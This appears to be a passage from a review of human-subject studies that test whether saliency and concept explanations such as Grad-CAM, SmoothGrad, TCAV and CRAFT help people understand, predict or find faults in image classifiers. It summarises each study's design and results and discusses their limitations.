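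Researchers still use this kind of task. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at maps of photographs with at least two objects and chose the class they thought the network was focusing on. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants named an object from a heat map and a masked copy of the picture. Both tasks favour maps that cover a recognisable object, so they have the same weakness as comparing maps with hand-drawn boxes.

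Selvaraju and colleagues' second study tested whether the maps help people judge which network to trust. It used VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, and only pictures that both had classified correctly. For each picture, 54 workers compared the two networks' maps and rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rating favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

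The workers did pick the better network, but guided backpropagation produced most of the effect. Its maps partly reproduce the photograph, and VGG-16's smaller filters may reproduce it more clearly than AlexNet's, so the workers may have preferred the clearer image. The study can't rule this out because it compared only one pair of networks.

Some newer studies also rely on ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students experienced in computer vision rated whether plain gradient maps gave enough information to understand a decision, and whether the maps made them trust it. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the parts of artworks they considered relevant to a class, such as "Virgin Mary", and then ranked seven maps, including one from Grad-CAM.

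Such ratings measure how convincing a map is or how well it matches a person's expectations. If a network relies on something unexpected, an accurate map may get a low rating. Networks and people may also use different regions. For a system that answers questions about pictures, Selvaraju and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.136 between Grad-CAM maps and the regions people looked at to answer the same questions.

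### The doctor and nurse classifier

Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to find a fault in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The training set contained 250 images of each from a search engine, and the network classified 82% of the test images correctly. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

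The researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same and retrained the network. Its accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. In the published examples, the new maps highlighted white coats and stethoscopes for doctors and short sleeves for nurses.

This is good evidence that correcting the data helped, but it doesn't show that the map was necessary. Sorting the network's mistakes by gender, or counting the men and women in the training images, could have raised the same suspicion. Selvaraju and colleagues don't describe any participants in this case, so we don't know whether other people would have drawn the same conclusion from the maps. A highlighted face could mean that the network used gender, age or a surgical mask, and the imbalance in the data made gender the likely explanation.

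### Captions with a known answer

Kim and colleagues used captioned pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers to test people's conclusions about whether each network relied more on the object or the caption. They already knew the answer from each network's accuracy on pictures without captions.

They then showed 50 online workers maps from two of the networks. One had learned from pictures whose captions always matched the class, and the other from pictures with random words as captions. Each worker saw maps from only one network and completed six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two mapping methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, workers saw four pictures with their maps, rated how important the object and the caption were on 10-point scales, and rated their own confidence on a 5-point scale.

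Workers using the maps chose the right answer only 52% of the time, when chance was 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. For taxis, both networks relied more on the object than on the caption. But workers thought the caption mattered more to the first network. They saw no clear difference for the second, even though its captions were random and gave it nothing useful to learn.

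Kim and colleagues contrast this with their TCAV scores, which closely matched the known answer. But the workers never saw those scores. The experiment shows that people misread two kinds of attribution map, but it doesn't show that concept scores would have helped them.

### Predicting the network's answers

A person who understands what a network relies on should be able to predict its answers for new pictures. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and one type of map, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. They saw no maps for the new pictures, so a map couldn't reveal the answer.

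Each of the three tasks used a different network. One network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which participants couldn't tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, the network had misclassified half of the pictures shown, so knowing the animals was no advantage.

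In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues later used the same procedure to test whether it helps to show people what a network responds to as well as where. Participants saw image crops illustrating each of CRAFT's concepts and maps of where the concepts appeared. The researchers also tested ACE, an older method that groups similar image segments into concepts. The table gives the percentage of the network's answers that participants predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds.

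| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map of eye-catching regions, made without the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| ACE | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

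Grad-CAM was the best attribution method for the huskies and wolves, where participants only had to notice that the network used the background. It didn't help significantly with the leaves, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did. This may be because the leaf task required seeing finer details, such as veins and edges. No method helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues then examined why maps sometimes fail. Faithfulness, measured with a deletion test, didn't predict usefulness. In the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best faithfulness scores. The complexity of the maps didn't explain why they failed with the foxes either.

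The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution maps fail when these regions look alike because the maps show "where" (the foxes' ears, for example) but not "what". This is plausible, but there were only three tasks, and other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tests the role of faithfulness more directly, though with time-series graphs instead of pictures. Participants predict a simulated AI system's answers from highlighted graphs. The highlighting overlaps with the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and each participant sees only one level. This design varies correctness alone, whereas a comparison of mapping methods also varies the sharpness and complexity of the maps.

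### Does it help to show "what" as well?

CRAFT's results with the huskies and wolves suggest that it does. Showing only the concepts worked about as well as Grad-CAM, and adding maps of the concepts raised participants' accuracy from 84.8% to 94.5%. For the leaves, however, the full version of CRAFT beat SmoothGrad by only 1.1 percentage points. The figures for the attribution methods are identical to those Colin and colleagues reported, so Fel and colleagues probably reused them. If so, the groups they compared took part at different times.

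On the fox task, participants who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than those who saw none. This counts against the idea that attribution maps failed on this task only because they didn't show what the network was detecting. CRAFT's concepts may have been too coarse to describe the difference between the foxes, or the network's mistakes may not have followed a rule that people could learn from 15 pictures.

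Fel and colleagues separately tested whether people could recognise CRAFT's concepts. Participants saw five crops from pictures of the same class and had to find the one that illustrated a different concept. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70.2% of the time and the 37 other participants 61.1%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. When the researchers split the concepts into narrower ones using an earlier layer, these figures rose to 74.8% and 67.0%, but only the increase among the other participants was significant.

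Elisha and colleagues also asked 58 participants to say whether each of their concepts was recognisable and to describe it briefly, then measured how similar the descriptions were. These studies test whether a concept means something to people, but not whether people can use it to work out what the network relies on.

### Maps of wrong answers can be convincing too

In a fourth group of experiments, participants judged whether the network was right. For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. They used photographs of birds, which few participants could identify, and of ordinary objects from ImageNet. They hid the class names in the main tests so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

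In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose both the class they thought was correct and the one they thought the network had predicted. The table gives the percentages for Grad-CAM.

| | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
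|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| Chose the correct class out of four | 71.2 | 26.4 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| Chose the network's prediction out of four | 69.2 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

Participants believed about two thirds of the wrong predictions about birds, which Kim, Meister and colleagues call confirmation bias. When the network was wrong, participants identified the class it had predicted about half the time, but they chose the correct class about as often as if they had guessed.

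We should expect some of this even from an accurate map, because a high score for the wrong bird may well come from the bird's head or wing. Selvaraju and colleagues had noticed that maps could make a network's mistakes look reasonable, and they saw this as an advantage. This helps someone investigate a known mistake, but it can mislead someone trying to spot one.

The map's overlap with the object had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in a prediction. Participants still valued explanations. To switch to a network without explanations, they wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

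*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises how HIVE tested networks that compare an image with patches from training pictures, partly because participants didn't see how strongly each patch had matched. That objection doesn't apply to the Grad-CAM results. The paper also argues that people give unreliable answers when they rate vague qualities on fine scales, which is less of a problem when they choose one class out of four.

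### Faults that nobody has mentioned

An engineer checking a network may not know what to look for, a situation Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to rely on an artificial clue in the training pictures, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A network counted as faulty if adding the clue to pictures of other classes made it choose the clue's associated class more than 85% of the time. For sound networks, the figure was below 10%.

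The researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible false clues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings for faulty networks. Influence functions, the third method in the table, show the training pictures that most affected a prediction.

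| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people somewhat more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the faulty networks. When people were warned, only the TCAV group rejected them. This fits how TCAV works, since someone who suspects a tag can test for that concept directly.

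Measurements of the attribution maps suggest why they didn't help more. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues compared maps for dog pictures that had a tag with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The average similarity of plain gradient maps to the ideal was 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that didn't, so a highlighted tag wasn't good evidence that the network used it. An engineer who examined only pictures without a tag could easily miss the fault, because the maps would have no tag to highlight. Blurred backgrounds were hard to detect with any of the methods, even for someone who knew about them.

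*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation can reveal unknown clues, and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective. But even when an explanation contains information that would separate faulty networks from sound ones, a person may not notice it.

### Why the results differ

The mapping method can't explain all the differences between these studies. SmoothGrad significantly helped people predict the husky and wolf network's answers, but it was one of the two methods that left the workers in Kim and colleagues' caption experiment close to chance. The husky and wolf task was easier. Participants saw 15 of the network's answers and could notice that snow went with one answer and grass with the other. The workers in the caption experiment had to judge which of two highlighted regions mattered more, so they had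 to compare brightness as well as position.

How people read the colours may also matter. *See What I Mean?* (2025) describes several steps between noticing a red region and understanding a network, including knowing how heat maps work and what the network was trained on. Participants in its survey see relevance maps in different colour scales.

We also can't assume that results for one mapping method apply to another. The participants in the caption experiment and in Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues' study didn't see Grad-CAM maps, so neither study shows how well people would have done with them. Grad-CAM's success with the huskies doesn't show this either, because the background fills much of a photograph, while a tag may be smaller than one cell of the map.

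Expertise may help, though the evidence is limited. Experts did better than other people at recognising CRAFT's concepts, but many people who failed to reject the faulty dog classifiers had trained models. Knowledge of the subject may matter more than knowledge of networks. Kim and colleagues showed a doctor TCAV scores for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The scores suggested that the network treated aneurysms as evidence for mild disease, although doctors associate them with a more severe stage. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor said she would want it to give aneurysms less weight for the mild grade. She could recognise the problem because she knew which signs belonged to each stage. But this was only one doctor, with no comparison group, and the researchers had chosen the concepts she looked at.
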